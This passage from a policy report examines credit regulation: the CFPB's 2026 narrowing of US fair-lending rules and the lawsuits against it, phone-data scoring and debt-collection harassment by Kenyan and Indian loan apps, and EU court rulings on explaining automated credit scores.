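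The bureau's legal argument, however, is about the Act's wording. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court held that employment law could forbid neutral job requirements that shut out Black workers. In later cases it has looked for statutory language about an action's consequences as well as its motive. The employment statute bans practices that "otherwise adversely affect" a worker's status, and the Fair Housing Act, which covers home sales, rentals and home loans, bans conduct that would "otherwise make unavailable" a home. The credit law has no such phrase. It forbids lenders to discriminate against an applicant "on the basis of" a protected trait, and the bureau reads that as banning only intentional discrimination.

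The best reply is that the Fair Housing Act's section on home loans has no language about effects either, yet the Supreme Court held in 2015 that it covers disparate impact. The bureau answers that this section sits close to one that does mention effects, and that it exempts property appraisers who consider factors other than race, sex and other protected traits. That exemption would be unnecessary if only intentional discrimination were illegal. The credit law has exemptions too, but they cover lenders that openly consider a protected trait, such as age.

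Opponents also relied on the Act's history. A 1976 Senate report said that courts and agencies were "free to look at the effects of a creditor's practices" and cited *Griggs*. In 1995 and 1997, Congress rejected bills that would have limited the Act to intentional discrimination. The bureau does not dispute what the report says, but holds that a committee report cannot add to the text Congress passed.

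Another objection was that the Act tells courts setting punitive damages to consider how far a violation was intentional, which implies that some violations are unintentional. The bureau replied that the phrase could distinguish degrees of intention, such as purpose and recklessness. A simpler answer is that a lender can break other parts of the Act by accident, for example by failing to send a refused applicant the required notice.

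The bureau's reading is plausible, but Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) notes that the agency had not taken this position in nearly 50 years. Two federal appeals courts had accepted the effects test for credit, though with little analysis, and the Supreme Court later vacated one of those rulings on other grounds. Two more appeals courts had assumed, without deciding, that the test applied, and the Supreme Court has never ruled on the question.

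Since a 2024 Supreme Court decision, judges must interpret statutes themselves instead of deferring to an agency. A borrower can therefore still argue in court that the Act covers disparate impact. Winning damages would be hard, because the Act protects lenders that follow an official regulation in good faith, even if a court later strikes it down.

### Quotas, costs and unintended bias

The bureau also worries that the effects test pushes lenders to take race into account. A lender that fears a lawsuit over unequal approvals may adjust its policies to even out approval rates, which the bureau compares to the racial balancing that the Constitution forbids governments to practise. It quotes Justice Antonin Scalia, who wrote that the equivalent rule for employers puts "a racial thumb on the scales". Opponents replied that the bureau had given no example of a lender doing this, and that credit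 differs from university admissions because a loan to one applicant need not prevent a loan to another.

The Upstart tests partly support both arguments. The monitor used estimates of race to compare models and would have favoured one partly for its racial results, which is the kind of choice the bureau objects to. But no model used race as an input, so applicants with the same records would have got the same answer. The expected cost fell on banks and investors. The two sides disagree about whether choosing a formula for its racial results is the same as treating people differently by race.

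The other practical argument is that lenders would spend less on compliance. The regulation applies to about 12,000 banks and other deposit-takers and 482,000 other lenders. The bureau expects them to save money on testing models, documenting business needs, looking for alternatives, training staff and defending lawsuits, but it had no data to estimate how much. It estimated that adapting to the change would cost each lender a one-off sum of no more than $5,600 to $9,600. Supporters of the rule also expected more experimentation and wider access to credit. The LexBlog commentary *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) argued that the change matters especially to firms that use algorithms to decide on loans.

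The bureau says that lenders will save by testing less, and that customers will lose little because other laws will keep lenders careful. A consumer group pointed out that these claims are in tension, since lenders will save little if they keep testing and customers will lose protection if they stop. The bureau answered that lenders would save on inspections either way. That is true, but the largest savings and the largest harms are both likely to come from loans the other laws do not cover. The bureau accepted that some people may be refused credit or pay more as a result. It declined to use its past settlements and inspections to estimate how many, because these cover an unknown share of all cases.

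Many opponents argued that intent is especially hard to prove when an automated model makes the decision. The bureau replied that liability for unintended effects could burden AI developers and hold back models that widen access to credit. It also said that a lender using a neutral criterion as a cover for discrimination would still be liable. It did not claim that this would catch every biased model, and it called the absence of liability for neutral practices "a choice of Congress".

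Some lenders that supported the rule asked the bureau to confirm that they could still estimate applicants' race to check their own results, as Upstart's monitor did. The bureau declined, saying adequate guidance would be too detailed for a regulation. A lender that wants to keep testing therefore has less legal reason to do so and no assurance about what it may do with the results.

### Advertisements, branches and special programmes

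Regulation B has long forbidden lenders to discourage people from applying because of a protected trait. Regulators used this ban against redlining, the practice of avoiding minority neighbourhoods, by treating decisions about branches and advertising as discouragement. The ban now covers only words and images directed at applicants or possible applicants. A lender breaks it only if the lender knows, or has reason to know, that the message would make a reasonable person expect a refusal or worse terms because of a protected trait.

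A lender's choice of where to open branches or advertise no longer counts as discouraging applicants. The commentary also states that encouraging one group to apply cannot discourage people the message was not meant for. State attorneys general warned that a lender might post a sign reading "Whites encouraged to apply". The rule still bans messages to the general public that express a discriminatory preference, so a sign in a shop window would be risky. An online advertisement that software shows only to selected people is harder to challenge, because those left out never see it. The bureau conceded that some people may not hear about available loans, and that elderly, minority and low-income customers, who rely more on branches, may lose convenient access to one.

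The third change affects special purpose credit programmes, which let lenders favour a disadvantaged group that would otherwise struggle to borrow. For-profit lenders may no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies. The bureau reasons that refusing credit on those grounds is already illegal, so nobody needs a programme to overcome it. That reasoning covers people who face intentional discrimination, but not those excluded by neutral criteria, such as people with short credit histories.

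Lenders may still base a programme on age, religion, marital status or income from public assistance. But they must now show that, without the programme, that trait would prevent each participant from getting the credit. Consumer groups argued that no for-profit lender could meet the new conditions. The objection is strong, because a lender that refused people for their religion would be breaking the Act. The bureau's example is an energy-saving loan for the elderly, but critics noted that the law already allows lenders to favour older applicants.

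Programmes based on place or income can continue without special status if they are open to people of every race and the criteria are not a cover for race. Upstart's proposed programme, with lower rates for people in certain places, might therefore survive if Upstart could show that it had not chosen the places for their racial make-up. PYMNTS's *CFPB Revokes Lending Guidance for Disadvantaged Borrowers* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the bureau also withdrew its earlier guidance on setting up special programmes.

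### Which borrowers are still protected

A borrower's protection now depends on the type of loan and the state. According to Financial Services Perspectives (2026), the remaining protections are the ban on disparate treatment (including through deliberate proxies), the Fair Housing Act and state laws.

| Type of loan | Intentional discrimination | Unintended, unjustified effects |
|---|---|---|
| Mortgage | Illegal under both federal Acts | Fair Housing Act still applies, as do some state laws |
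| Credit card, car loan, personal or student loan | Illegal under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act | No liability under that Act on the bureau's reading; some state laws apply |

A bank could still face a disparate-impact claim if it declined every mortgage under $100,000 and so turned away most buyers in Black districts. If a card issuer used a neutral rule with the same result, its customers would have to rely on state law or persuade a court that the bureau is wrong.

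Neither the bureau nor the president can remove the protection for mortgages, because it rests on a Supreme Court ruling. But the 2025 executive order directed agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority, so borrowers may have to depend on private lawsuits and the states.

Massachusetts had already acted in July 2025, when its attorney general, Andrea Campbell, announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student lender that used AI models to decide on applications. She alleged that Earnest had not tested its models properly for unequal effects. One input was the average loan default rate at the applicant's college, which she said disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants in both approvals and loan terms. The Student Borrower Protection Center had objected to Upstart's use of school data for a similar reason, saying that applicants were charged according to their classmates'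 records.

Earnest settled, so no court ruled on the allegations. Campbell used the state's consumer-protection law as well as the federal credit law. The state law does not depend on the CFPB, but lenders can now dispute any part of such a case that relies on the federal effects test. State attorneys general can also enforce the federal credit law and its regulations, but they told the CFPB that the narrower ban on discouragement would limit this power.

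### How much of the gap is unintended

Whether the change matters in practice depends partly on why lending gaps exist. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, a 2025 paper by the Federal Reserve economists Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo that the bureau cites, examined mortgage refusals. Minority applicants had lower credit scores and borrowed more relative to their means, and such differences explained most of the gap in refusals. The economists attributed at least part of the remaining gap, one to two percentage points, to risk factors missing from their data.

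This supports the bureau's view that deliberate discrimination is no longer the main problem. It also means a law that bans only deliberate discrimination does nothing about most of the gap. Some of the gap reflects real differences in risk, which the effects test allowed lenders to consider. The test mattered for the part that a lender could remove at little cost.

Price differences are harder to explain by risk. Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2022), in *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era*, studied mortgages guaranteed by the government-backed companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. These companies charge lenders a fee for taking on the risk, which they set using a grid of credit scores and loan sizes relative to the home's value. Two borrowers in the same cell of the grid pose the same credit risk to the lender, so a difference in their interest rates must have another cause.

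An early version of the study found that Black and Hispanic borrowers paid interest rates 0.079 percentage points higher on loans to buy a home, or about $237 a year on a $300,000 mortgage, and that the gap was about 40% smaller at online lenders. In the published version, the gap at online lenders was similar to that at other lenders on these guaranteed loans, and smaller only on some loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration. Replacing loan officers with software therefore did not reliably remove the gap. One possible reason is that lenders charge more to people who are less likely to shop around, and software can do this without information about race.

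Bhutta and Hizmo's *Do Minorities Pay More for Mortgages?* (2021) also found that minority borrowers paid higher interest rates on federally insured mortgages, but those borrowers had paid less upfront in return. The price gap disappeared once the study counted the upfront payments. Comparing interest rates alone can therefore overstate discrimination, at least on that type of loan.

In *How Costly Is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) found that credit scores predict default less accurately for minority and low-income applicants, mainly because their credit files contain less information, a cause that involves neither prejudice nor proxies.

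An invented example shows how this can lead to refusals. In each of two groups, half the applicants have a 2% chance of default and half have an 18% chance. The lender approves anyone whose estimated chance is 8% or less. In the first group, applicants have long credit files, so the lender can tell the two halves apart and approves the lower-risk half. In the second, the files are so thin that the lender estimates the average, 10%, for everyone and refuses them all. The groups are equally creditworthy, and the lender's estimates are correct on average for each group.

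Blattner and Nelson estimated that making scores equally precise would cut the gap in approvals by about half. A ban on intentional discrimination cannot address this problem. The effects test could do so only if the lender had better information, because no formula can recover information missing from a credit file.

### The lawsuits

The first challenge came on 27 May 2026, in the federal court in Washington, DC. The civil-rights group National Fair Housing Alliance (2026), the non-profit Rise Economy, and two companies, BLDS and SolasAI, sued the bureau and its acting director, Russell Vought. The companies sell statistical analysis and software for checking whether lending is fair, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy groups and private companies file lawsuit against revised ECOA rule* (2026). Their commercial interest in the effects test may help the case, because US courts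 hear only plaintiffs who can show that a rule harms them.

The plaintiffs argue that the bureau misread the Act on all three changes (Mayer Brown, 2026). Good Morning America's *Fair housing groups file lawsuit* reports that they fear lenders will market to mostly white neighbourhoods and leave minority communities to high-cost lenders.

They also make procedural claims. Orrick's *Fair lending groups sue CFPB over Reg B final rule* (2026) lists allegations that the bureau acted arbitrarily and skipped required steps, and that the acting director's appointment alone makes the rule invalid. If the court agreed about the appointment, it could cancel the rule without deciding what the Act means, and a later director could issue the same rule again.

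Critics had already complained to the bureau that the 30-day comment period, which included Thanksgiving, was too short. The bureau replied that the number and detail of the comments showed that people had enough time. That answer is fair for people who wanted to object, but less so for researchers who might have supplied the data on costs and harms that the bureau said it lacked.

On 29 October the National Urban League, a civil-rights organisation, and an association of community development groups filed a second suit in the federal court in Massachusetts. The National Consumer Law Center and the Legal Defense Fund represent them, according to Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026). The Legal Defense Fund is asking the court to restore the effects test, which it relied on when it pressed Upstart for a fairer model.

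## Loan apps that score borrowers from their phones

The dispute over US credit rules concerns people who have at least a thin credit file. Many people in Kenya and India have none, and app-based lenders judge them by what is on their phones instead. In Kenya, these lenders grew with mobile money, which lets people pay and be paid by phone without a bank account, and with demand for quick loans from people without a steady income. According to the *Guidance Note for Digital Credit Providers* (2023) from Kenya's Office of the Data Protection Commissioner, customers apply through an app and can have the money within minutes, without long paperwork or collateral.

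### From a phone to a score

A newly installed loan app asks for permission to read parts of the phone. On Android, an app with access to text messages can read all of them, and an app with access to contacts can copy the whole list. The regulator found that Kenyan lenders collected call and text-message logs, details of the phone, photos and Facebook contacts.

The text messages are probably the most useful part. M-Pesa, Kenya's main mobile money service, confirms each payment by text with the amount and the new balance, so a program can turn a few months of messages into something like a bank statement. It can then feed the totals into an ordinary credit model. In an invented example, a lender calculates

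*z* = −1 − 0.05 × (thousands of shillings received per month) + 0.3 × (recent payment reminders from other lenders)

and converts *z* into a probability of default with the logistic function. A market trader who receives Sh30,000 a month and has no reminders has *z* = −2.5 and a 7.6% chance of default. If her phone also holds five reminders from other apps, *z* rises to −1 and the chance to 27%. A lender that stops at 15% would approve her in the first case and refuse her in the second.

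The first score does not have to be very accurate, because lenders start with small loans and raise the limit for customers who repay on time. After a few loans, a lender's own record of a customer may well predict repayment better than anything on her phone.

The value of contacts and photos for scoring is less clear. A lender could check whether an applicant's contacts include people who defaulted, and lenders told the Kenyan regulator that they need comprehensive information to assess risk. The regulator was unconvinced and suggested that mobile banking history or M-Pesa messages may be enough. Researchers at Strathmore University in Nairobi also concluded that most lending apps collect far more data than they need, according to Global Voices' *Kenyan money lending apps invade borrowers' privacy to recover debts* (2024).

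### What a German furniture shop learned from its website

The best-known evidence that such data can replace a credit file comes from a German online furniture shop that let customers with good credit pay after delivery, in effect giving them a short loan. Wang (2019) explains in *On the Rise of FinTechs (Discussion)* that in October 2015 the shop began using ten variables from customers' website visits, including device type and time of day, to predict who would fail to pay. The shop didn't need to access data stored on anyone's phone to collect them.

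Berg, Burg and colleagues (2020), in *On the Rise of FinTechs*, analysed more than 250,000 of the shop's purchases. They compared this "digital footprint" with the score from a credit bureau, a company that collects people's borrowing records. The usual measure of predictive power is the AUC, which Alcarva also used. It is how often a score rates a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen payer.

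The footprint alone predicted default at least as well as the bureau score alone, and the two together did better than either. An invented example with four customers shows how two equally good scores can improve each other:

| Customer | Outcome | Bureau risk points | Footprint risk points | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Defaulted | 8 | 3 | 11 |
| B | Defaulted | 4 | 7 | 11 |
| C | Paid | 5 | 2 | 7 |
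| D | Paid | 2 | 5 | 7 |

A defaulter can be paired with a payer in four ways. The bureau points rank three of these pairs correctly but misrank the pair B and C. The footprint points also rank three correctly but misrank the pair A and D. Each score therefore has an AUC of 0.75, and because they misrank different pairs, their total ranks all four correctly. Real scores overlap much more, so the gain from combining them is far smaller.

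Berg and colleagues found that the footprint predicted default about as well for customers with no bureau score as for everyone else, which is their most relevant result for countries with few credit files. The footprint therefore supplies some of the information missing from thin files. According to Blattner and Nelson, lenders refuse creditworthy people because that information is missing. The shop's default rate also fell after it started using the footprint.

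The comparison may make the digital footprint look too strong relative to the bureau score. The shop offered deferred payment only to customers it already considered creditworthy, so the people with the worst bureau scores were probably missing from the data. Bureau scores appear less predictive when everyone left has a fairly good one. The findings also may not apply to Kenyan market traders, whose circumstances are very different from those of German furniture buyers. A cheap phone may predict default mainly because it reveals a low income.

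Even so, the study weakens the case for intrusive apps. A shop using only data that any website can collect scored borrowers as well as a credit bureau did, so a lender that wants to copy a customer's contacts should have to show what the contacts add to its scoring.

Lenders judged people by personal details long before smartphones. Wang reproduces credit evaluations from the 1930s, which recorded that an applicant's teeth were far apart or that neighbours thought she was good-hearted. An app can collect an applicant's contact list in seconds, while the investigators who wrote those evaluations had to question the neighbours.

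### Who gained credit, and were they better off?

Kenya's licensed digital lenders had issued 9.6 million loans worth Sh165.1 billion by August 2026, according to Capital FM Kenya's *CBK licenses 29 more digital lenders, taking total to 281* (2026). The average loan was about Sh17,200, or $132. The amount outstanding doubled in the year to June 2026, reaching Sh153.8 billion, according to The Rio Times' *Kenya Digital Loan Book Doubles in a Year* (2026). Few banks could profit from loans this small if each one needed an interview and paperwork, so the apps have very likely reached many people whom banks did not serve.

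These figures count loans, and one person can take out several. They also don't show whether borrowers ended up better off. Business Daily's *Average digital loan jumps to Sh16,341 as more Kenyans borrow* attributes some of the growth to borrowing for food and fees. A loan for school fees can keep a child in class until the next harvest or payday, but if the family's income no longer covers its costs, the loan only postpones the shortage and adds interest. Repayment doesn't show that a borrower is better off either, since they may have repaid one app with a loan from another.

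Lenders have the data for a better test of how loans affect borrowers. Applicants who score just above the cut-off are nearly identical to those who score just below it, but only the first group gets a loan. A researcher who surveyed both groups a year later about missed meals, school attendance and total debt could attribute most of the difference between them to the loan.

### Reputation as collateral

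Small unsecured loans are hard to collect. The lender has no property to seize, and taking someone to court over Sh17,000 would usually cost more than it recovered. The contact list gives the lender another way to pressure the borrower.

To teach lenders the law, the Kenyan regulator invented a lender called Happy Loans, whose collateral is the customer's reputation among friends, colleagues and the public. The app copies everything on the phone to the company's servers, ostensibly to assess risk, and keeps it in case the customer fails to pay. In a later example, the company sets up a WhatsApp group of people from a borrower's contact list. The story closely resembles real complaints. Global Voices reports that contacts receive messages shaming the borrower, and that people only one day late have received threats.

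The permission that makes this possible looks harmless when the borrower grants it. The problem is latent, in the sense used earlier, because the harm appears only when a borrower pays late. Deleting the app does not remove the risk, since the lender already has a copy of the data. Much of the harm falls on people who never borrowed.

### Kenya's rulings and fines

By the end of September 2022, Kenya's Office of the Data Protection Commissioner had accepted 555 complaints for investigation, of which 299 (54%) concerned digital lenders. Its *ODPC to Audit 40 Digital Lenders and Issues Enforcement Notice* (2022) names 40 lenders and apps whose handling of data the office would examine, including the well-known Tala and Branch and many obscure ones. They were listed because people had complained about them, not because the office had found a violation.

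Whitepath owned two of the apps, Instarcash and Zuricash. The regulator received nearly 150 complaints that Whitepath's apps had taken people's phone contacts and sent them unwanted messages, according to The Star's *Digital credit provider fined Sh5m for personal data breach* (2023). The regulator ordered the company to fix the problem in January 2023 and fined it Sh5 million that April for failing to comply. The fine was about Sh33,000 per complaint, roughly the value of two average loans today.

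TechCabal's *Kenyan digital lender Whitepath fined $2,000 for unlawful data use* (2025) reports that Whitepath received a second penalty, of Sh250,000, for listing a man as a loan guarantor without his consent and having him called when the borrower defaulted. Kenya News Agency's *ODPC issues penalty notices totaling Sh 9,375,000* records that another lender, Mulla Pride, had to pay Sh2,975,000 for threatening messages and calls that used contact details it had obtained from third parties.

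A ruling from March 2026 shows the limits of enforcement. A man complained that a lender trading as TumaCash kept demanding that he repay a loan he had never taken, even after he disputed it with the company. The lender did not reply to the regulator, and nobody established how it got the man's number. In *ODPC Complaint No. 2036 of 2025* (2026), the Office of the Data Protection Commissioner found the lender liable because it had not shown that it was using his data lawfully, and issued an enforcement notice. The man had asked for compensation and for the company to delete his data, but the final orders include neither.

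Borrowers can document harassment more easily than an unfair credit decision because they can, for example, keep a screenshot of a message sent to their employer about the debt. Individual complaints were enough to prove that harassment occurred without a statistical study, but they are a poor guide to how common it is, because complaints also increase when more people learn where to send them.

### What the rules now forbid

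The Central Bank of Kenya (2022) issued regulations that require digital lenders to hold a licence. An applicant must submit its data protection policies and its pricing model, and the central bank can revoke the licence of a lender that harms its customers. For a company with millions of loans, losing its licence would be much worse than a Sh5 million fine.

India's central bank raised similar concerns in its Digital Lending Directions of 8 May 2025, including privacy breaches, unethical debt recovery, exorbitant interest and the uncontrolled use of third parties (Reserve Bank of India, 2025). The directions consolidate its earlier instructions, cover banks and regulated non-bank lenders, and make each lender fully responsible for any outside company whose app it uses.

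The two sets of rules limit phone data in different ways:

| Clause | Limit | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Kenya, regulation 20 | A lender may not open a customer's contacts to message them about late payment, call or message contacts without authorisation, or post personal details to shame the customer | Reading contacts to calculate a score |
| Kenya, regulation 26 | A lender may collect only what it reasonably needs to assess, approve, pay out and collect a loan | Who decides what is reasonable, and whether contacts help with "collection" |
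| India, paragraph 12(i) | An app may not access files, media, contacts, call logs or telephony functions "in any case" | Text messages, which the clause does not name |
| India, paragraph 12(i) | An app may use the camera, microphone or location once, with explicit consent, for sign-up and identity checks | Little |
| India, paragraph 12(ii) to (iv) | Customers can refuse particular uses of their data, withdraw consent and demand deletion, and must agree before a lender shares data, unless the law requires sharing | Whether a lender may turn down someone who refuses |
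| India, paragraph 13 | An outside company working for the lender may store only basic details, such as name and address | What the lender itself stores, subject to a published policy |

The Kenyan data regulator closed part of the first gap in its 2023 guidance, which told lenders that collecting phone numbers from a customer's contact list is unlawful without each contact's consent. Getting consent from 300 people for a $130 loan is unrealistic, so this comes close to a ban. Kenya's data protection law also covers lenders that the 2022 regulations exempt, such as banks.

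The gap over text messages in India matters more. The clause ends its list of forbidden items with "etc.", so a court or the Reserve Bank could decide that the list includes messages. Otherwise, a lender could argue that it needs to read a customer's payment alerts and has her consent. The Kenyan regulator openly prefers this kind of data. But messages name the people who sent or received the money, and the same permission exposes private conversations, so even this less intrusive method reveals information about third parties. An app that let customers upload a transaction statement would avoid most of this.

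Kenya's rules also give lenders less to gain from relentlessly chasing borrowers. Once a loan goes bad, the lender can recover only the principal, interest up to the same amount, and reasonable costs. On a Sh10,000 debt, that is at most Sh20,000 plus costs, however long the collectors keep calling.

### What had changed by late 2026

Kenya had licensed 281 digital lenders by October 2026, out of more than 900 that had applied since March 2022. Capital FM Kenya reports that many of the remaining applicants had not yet submitted documents the central bank required. Licensing took years, and borrowers cannot assume that anyone has checked an app. The public can report unlicensed lenders to the central bank.

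Violations have continued. Business Daily's *Spam messaging, doxing* found that digital lenders dominated recent rulings by the data regulator and the courts. When one lender challenged its fine, the High Court upheld the regulator's position. The loan book doubled in a year, which suggests that the rules have not severely restricted credit. That growth is weaker evidence of whether the rules protect borrowers, since a lender can grow with or without harassing people.

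The 2022 clauses may not stay in force. In August 2025 the Central Bank of Kenya (2025) published draft regulations that would require lenders that do not take deposits to be licensed or registered, whether or not they work through an app. Mungai, in *How CBK's new rules are set to reshape Kenya's digital lending market*, argues that the market had eroded borrowers' trust for too long.

The Reserve Bank of India repeated the ban on phone data almost word for word in its November 2025 rules for non-bank lenders and kept it in the July 2026 update. It also set up a public directory of lending apps. Lenders had until 15 June 2025 to report every app they use, and a senior official at each lender must certify that the apps follow the data rules.

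The directory can help someone check whether an app that claims to work with a bank really does. It does not guarantee good conduct, because the Reserve Bank of India publishes the lenders' entries without validating them. The directions also bind only regulated lenders and the companies that work for them. An illegal app with no regulated lender behind it has no licence to lose, and the ban reaches it only through the police, the courts or the app stores.

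### Does tapping "accept" justify it?

Kenyan law, like European data protection law, requires consent to be free, specific and informed. The typical loan app fails to meet at least two of these requirements, because borrowers tap once to accept a long document that covers the loan, the use of their data and everything else. The regulator told lenders that accepting terms and conditions does not count as consent to the use of personal data. Lenders must ask for that consent separately and be able to prove that the customer gave it.

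Better screens could fix that, but they could not make the choice free, because a customer who refuses gets no loan. Denying the loan is not always unfair. A lender that knows nothing about an applicant has good reason to refuse, and a bank that asks for payslips does not violate anyone's freedom. The fairness depends on whether the lender needs the data. Under the Kenyan guidance, processing must be more than convenient or standard practice to count as necessary, and it does not count if the lender could realistically achieve the same aim with less data. A lender that can score people from their payment records does not need their photos, and making the loan depend on photos uses the customer's need for money to extract data.

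A defender of the apps could reply that adults should be free to trade some privacy for a loan. Someone with no credit file and no property may prefer that to going without, and a ban would take the choice away. Suppose, with invented numbers, that using contact lists helps a lender cut defaults from 12% to 11%, and that the lender loses the whole loan when someone defaults. The charge it needs to break even falls from 13.6% to 12.4%, which saves a borrower about Sh217 on a Sh17,000 loan. Some people would share their contacts for that saving, and for an applicant close to the cut-off, the better prediction could decide whether she gets the loan.

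The reply has some force for the borrower's own data, but it fails for her contacts. She cannot agree on behalf of the people in her phone, who get no loan and may get the threatening messages. A guarantor accepts the risk knowingly, but no one had asked the man Whitepath listed as one.

Access to a borrower's contacts can also reduce defaults without improving the lender's predictions, because people who fear humiliation repay the loan before they buy food. A lender could call this an honest form of collateral, and some borrowers might knowingly offer it, but only if the app told them that the lender would inform their family and employer if they paid late. Few lenders would disclose this, and both countries now forbid lenders from contacting people in this way.

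India's flat ban is the better approach for contacts and photos because it applies even if the borrower consents. It is also easier to enforce, since anyone can check which permissions an app requests, while deciding what a lender "reasonably" needs takes an investigation. Kenya's test of necessity is better for payment records, provided that someone other than the lender applies it. Those records are useful for judging whether someone can repay, and a flat ban would hurt people who have no other proof of income.

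## The SCHUFA ruling and the European law on automated credit decisions

The rules for loan apps in Kenya and India mainly limit which data a lender may take. Two recent European court cases concern a later step, when a company has turned a person's data into a score and the person wants to know how. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that computers make alone. Until 2023 it was unclear whether that covered credit scores, because the company that calculates a score is often not the one that refuses the loan.

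### A refusal that nobody could explain

SCHUFA, a private German credit bureau, holds data on about 68 million people, nearly every adult in the country, according to *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by the federation of German consumer organisations (vzbv). It sells lenders, phone companies and online shops a score that predicts whether a customer will pay.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) decided *OQ v Land Hessen* in 2023. The case began when a lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and asked it to delete entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the inputs and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

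OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse in October 2018. The commissioner rejected the complaint in June 2020, and she took the matter to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. The judges noticed that, under SCHUFA's reading of the law, nobody would owe her an explanation, because SCHUFA had not made the decision and the lender did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. They asked the EU court how to interpret the GDPR.

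### Why a score can be a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. On 7 December 2023 the CJEU ruled that SCHUFA's scoring fell under this article. It held that the word "decision" is broad enough to include a calculated probability that someone will repay. A computer produced that probability without human help. The effect on OQ was significant because, as the Wiesbaden court had found, banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low.

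A score is therefore itself an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it. The judges also relied on the gap that the Wiesbaden court had described. If the score were only a preparatory step, companies could avoid Article 22 by having a bureau calculate the score and a bank refuse credit.

The ruling does more than give people a right to information, because Article 22 bans such decisions in principle. It allows them only if they are necessary for a contract, if a law authorises them and protects the people affected, or if the person has explicitly consented. The law most likely to exempt SCHUFA was a section of the German data protection act, but the Wiesbaden court doubted that the section was valid, partly because it regulated the use of scores and not their creation. The CJEU left that question to the German judges, but warned that if the section was invalid, SCHUFA's scoring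 would breach the ban.

A weak point in the court's reasoning is that it relied on the Wiesbaden judges' description of how banks behave. Verfassungsblog (2023), a site for legal scholarship, noted this reliance and added that it was far from obvious that a score is a decision. The same score could be a decision at a bank that follows it almost automatically, but only evidence at a bank that gives more weight to income and its own records. That distinction makes sense as policy, since a score that rarely changes the outcome does little harm. But an applicant cannot see how much weight the bank gave the score, and SCHUFA may not know either.

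A bank would not necessarily avoid Article 22 by adding an employee at the end of an automated credit process. If the employee can only explain the decision, as at some banks in the ECB's workshops, the decision is still automated.

### What a useful explanation contains

The second case, the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), began when an Austrian operator refused a woman known as CK a phone contract worth €10 a month. An automated assessment by the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy enough. The data protection authority ordered the company to explain its logic, and a court confirmed in 2019 that it had not done so. The company had said only that it gave certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". The information it sent her even suggested that her credit was very good.

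When the city of Vienna declined to enforce the order, CK went to court again. The Vienna judges appointed an expert, who said that the company should disclose her data, the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data earned the same value. He also wanted the company to hand over a list of scores produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check its disclosures.

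In February 2025 the CJEU confirmed that the GDPR gives people in CK's position a right to an explanation. The company must describe, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that CK can understand which of her data it used and how. It must do this even if its model is complicated. Neither a formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because most people could not understand them. The judges suggested that telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result might be sufficient.

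The explanation is meant to let someone contest the decision. That is a higher standard than the one for a US adverse action notice, which only has to name the main reasons.

The CJEU also rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever disclosure would reveal a business secret. A company that claims secrecy must now give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the applicant may see. The same applies to other people's data, such as the list of scores the expert wanted.

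This is a reasonable compromise, but CK may never be able to verify the explanation herself. A company could send her a clear and plausible account that does not match what its program did, as Dun & Bradstreet's first answer apparently did not. Only someone with access to the model can detect the mismatch, so the right to an explanation depends on authorities having the staff and expertise to check.

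### Two ways to explain a refusal

Companies commonly explain a model's result by dividing the score among the inputs or by identifying a change that would have altered the result. In an invented example, a lender's model looks at whether an applicant missed a payment in the past year and whether she has nearly used up her credit card limit. The lender refuses anyone whose estimated chance of default is above 10%.

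| Missed a payment? | Card nearly full? | Chance of default | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 4% | Approved |
| Yes | No | 8% | Approved |
| No | Yes | 6% | Approved |
| Yes | Yes | 18% | Refused |

Maria has missed a payment and her card is nearly full, so the lender refuses her. Her risk is 14 points higher than that of an applicant with neither problem. To divide those 14 points, the lender can use Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for sharing a team's winnings according to what each member adds. The calculation introduces the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and averages what each one adds:

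- If the missed payment comes first, it adds 4 points (from 4% to 8%), and the card then adds 10 (from 8% to 18%).
- If the card comes first, it adds 2 points (from 4% to 6%), and the missed payment then adds 12 (from 6% to 18%).

On average the missed payment adds (4 + 12)/2 = 8 points and the card adds (10 + 2)/2 = 6. The two shares always add up to the full difference, which is the method's main attraction. With 12 inputs there are about 479 million possible orders, so software uses shortcuts or estimates the average from a sample of them.

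Paying down the card would cut Maria's risk from 18% to 8%, and the lender would approve her. But if the card accounts for 6 points, she might expect her risk to fall only to 12%, which is still too high. The two problems raise her risk much more together than apart, and a Shapley value splits that extra risk between them.

The result also depends on whom the lender compares her with. If most of its applicants have nearly full cards, it might compare her with a typical applicant whose risk is 6%. The method then attributes all 12 points of the difference to the missed payment and none to the card. Both calculations are correct, so a lender can change the stated reason without changing the model. It can also hide a reason by accident. If it records card debt in two overlapping inputs, the method may split the 6 points between them, and neither may appear on a short list of the main factors.

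The other kind of explanation is a counterfactual. Maria's would read, "If your card balance had been lower, we would have approved you." It is short, requires no mathematics and reveals little about the model, so it suits both the applicant and a company worried about its secrets. The CJEU suggested that this kind of explanation might be sufficient.

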